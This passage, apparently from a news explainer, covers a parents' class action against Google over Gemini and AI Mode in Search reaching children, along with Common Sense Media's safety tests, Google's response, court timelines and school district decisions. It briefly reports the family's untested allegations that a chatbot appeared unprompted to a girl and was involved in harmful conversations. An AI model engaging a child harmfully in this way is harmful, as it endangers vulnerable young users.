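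EdTech Law Center brought that case with another firm and is also one of the four groups behind the parents' class action. Its account gives only the family's side, and no court has tested the allegations in either case. According to the law center, the chatbot appeared one day in Google Search without the girl having looked for one. If that is accurate, it shows why some parents are as concerned about the AI in Search as about the Gemini app.

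AI Mode did well on suicide and self-harm in Common Sense Media's tests, but the tests came after the conversations in the lawsuit, so Google may have improved AI Mode in the meantime. The tests also can't show how it would respond to a child who had been writing to it for months.

### Google's reply and the next dates

Google told the Associated Press that it would review the parents' claims. It said that it designs its tools to support learning, "not maximize screen time or engagement", and that it gives schools control over the technology in their classrooms. In the statement quoted by KSL, Google didn't offer to change the plan for Search.

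A company normally has 21 days to respond after being formally served with a federal lawsuit, or 60 days if it agrees to skip that step, and courts often allow more time. Google will probably first ask the court to dismiss the case or move it to another court. A judge would also have to approve the class before the eight parents could represent families across the country. A final decision is therefore very unlikely before the new settings arrive.

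Those settings should arrive in early 2027. New York's advisory group is due to recommend next steps on AI in April, and Los Angeles has scheduled AI committee meetings until the same month. Both districts will probably have to choose a search engine before they finish deciding what to do about AI.
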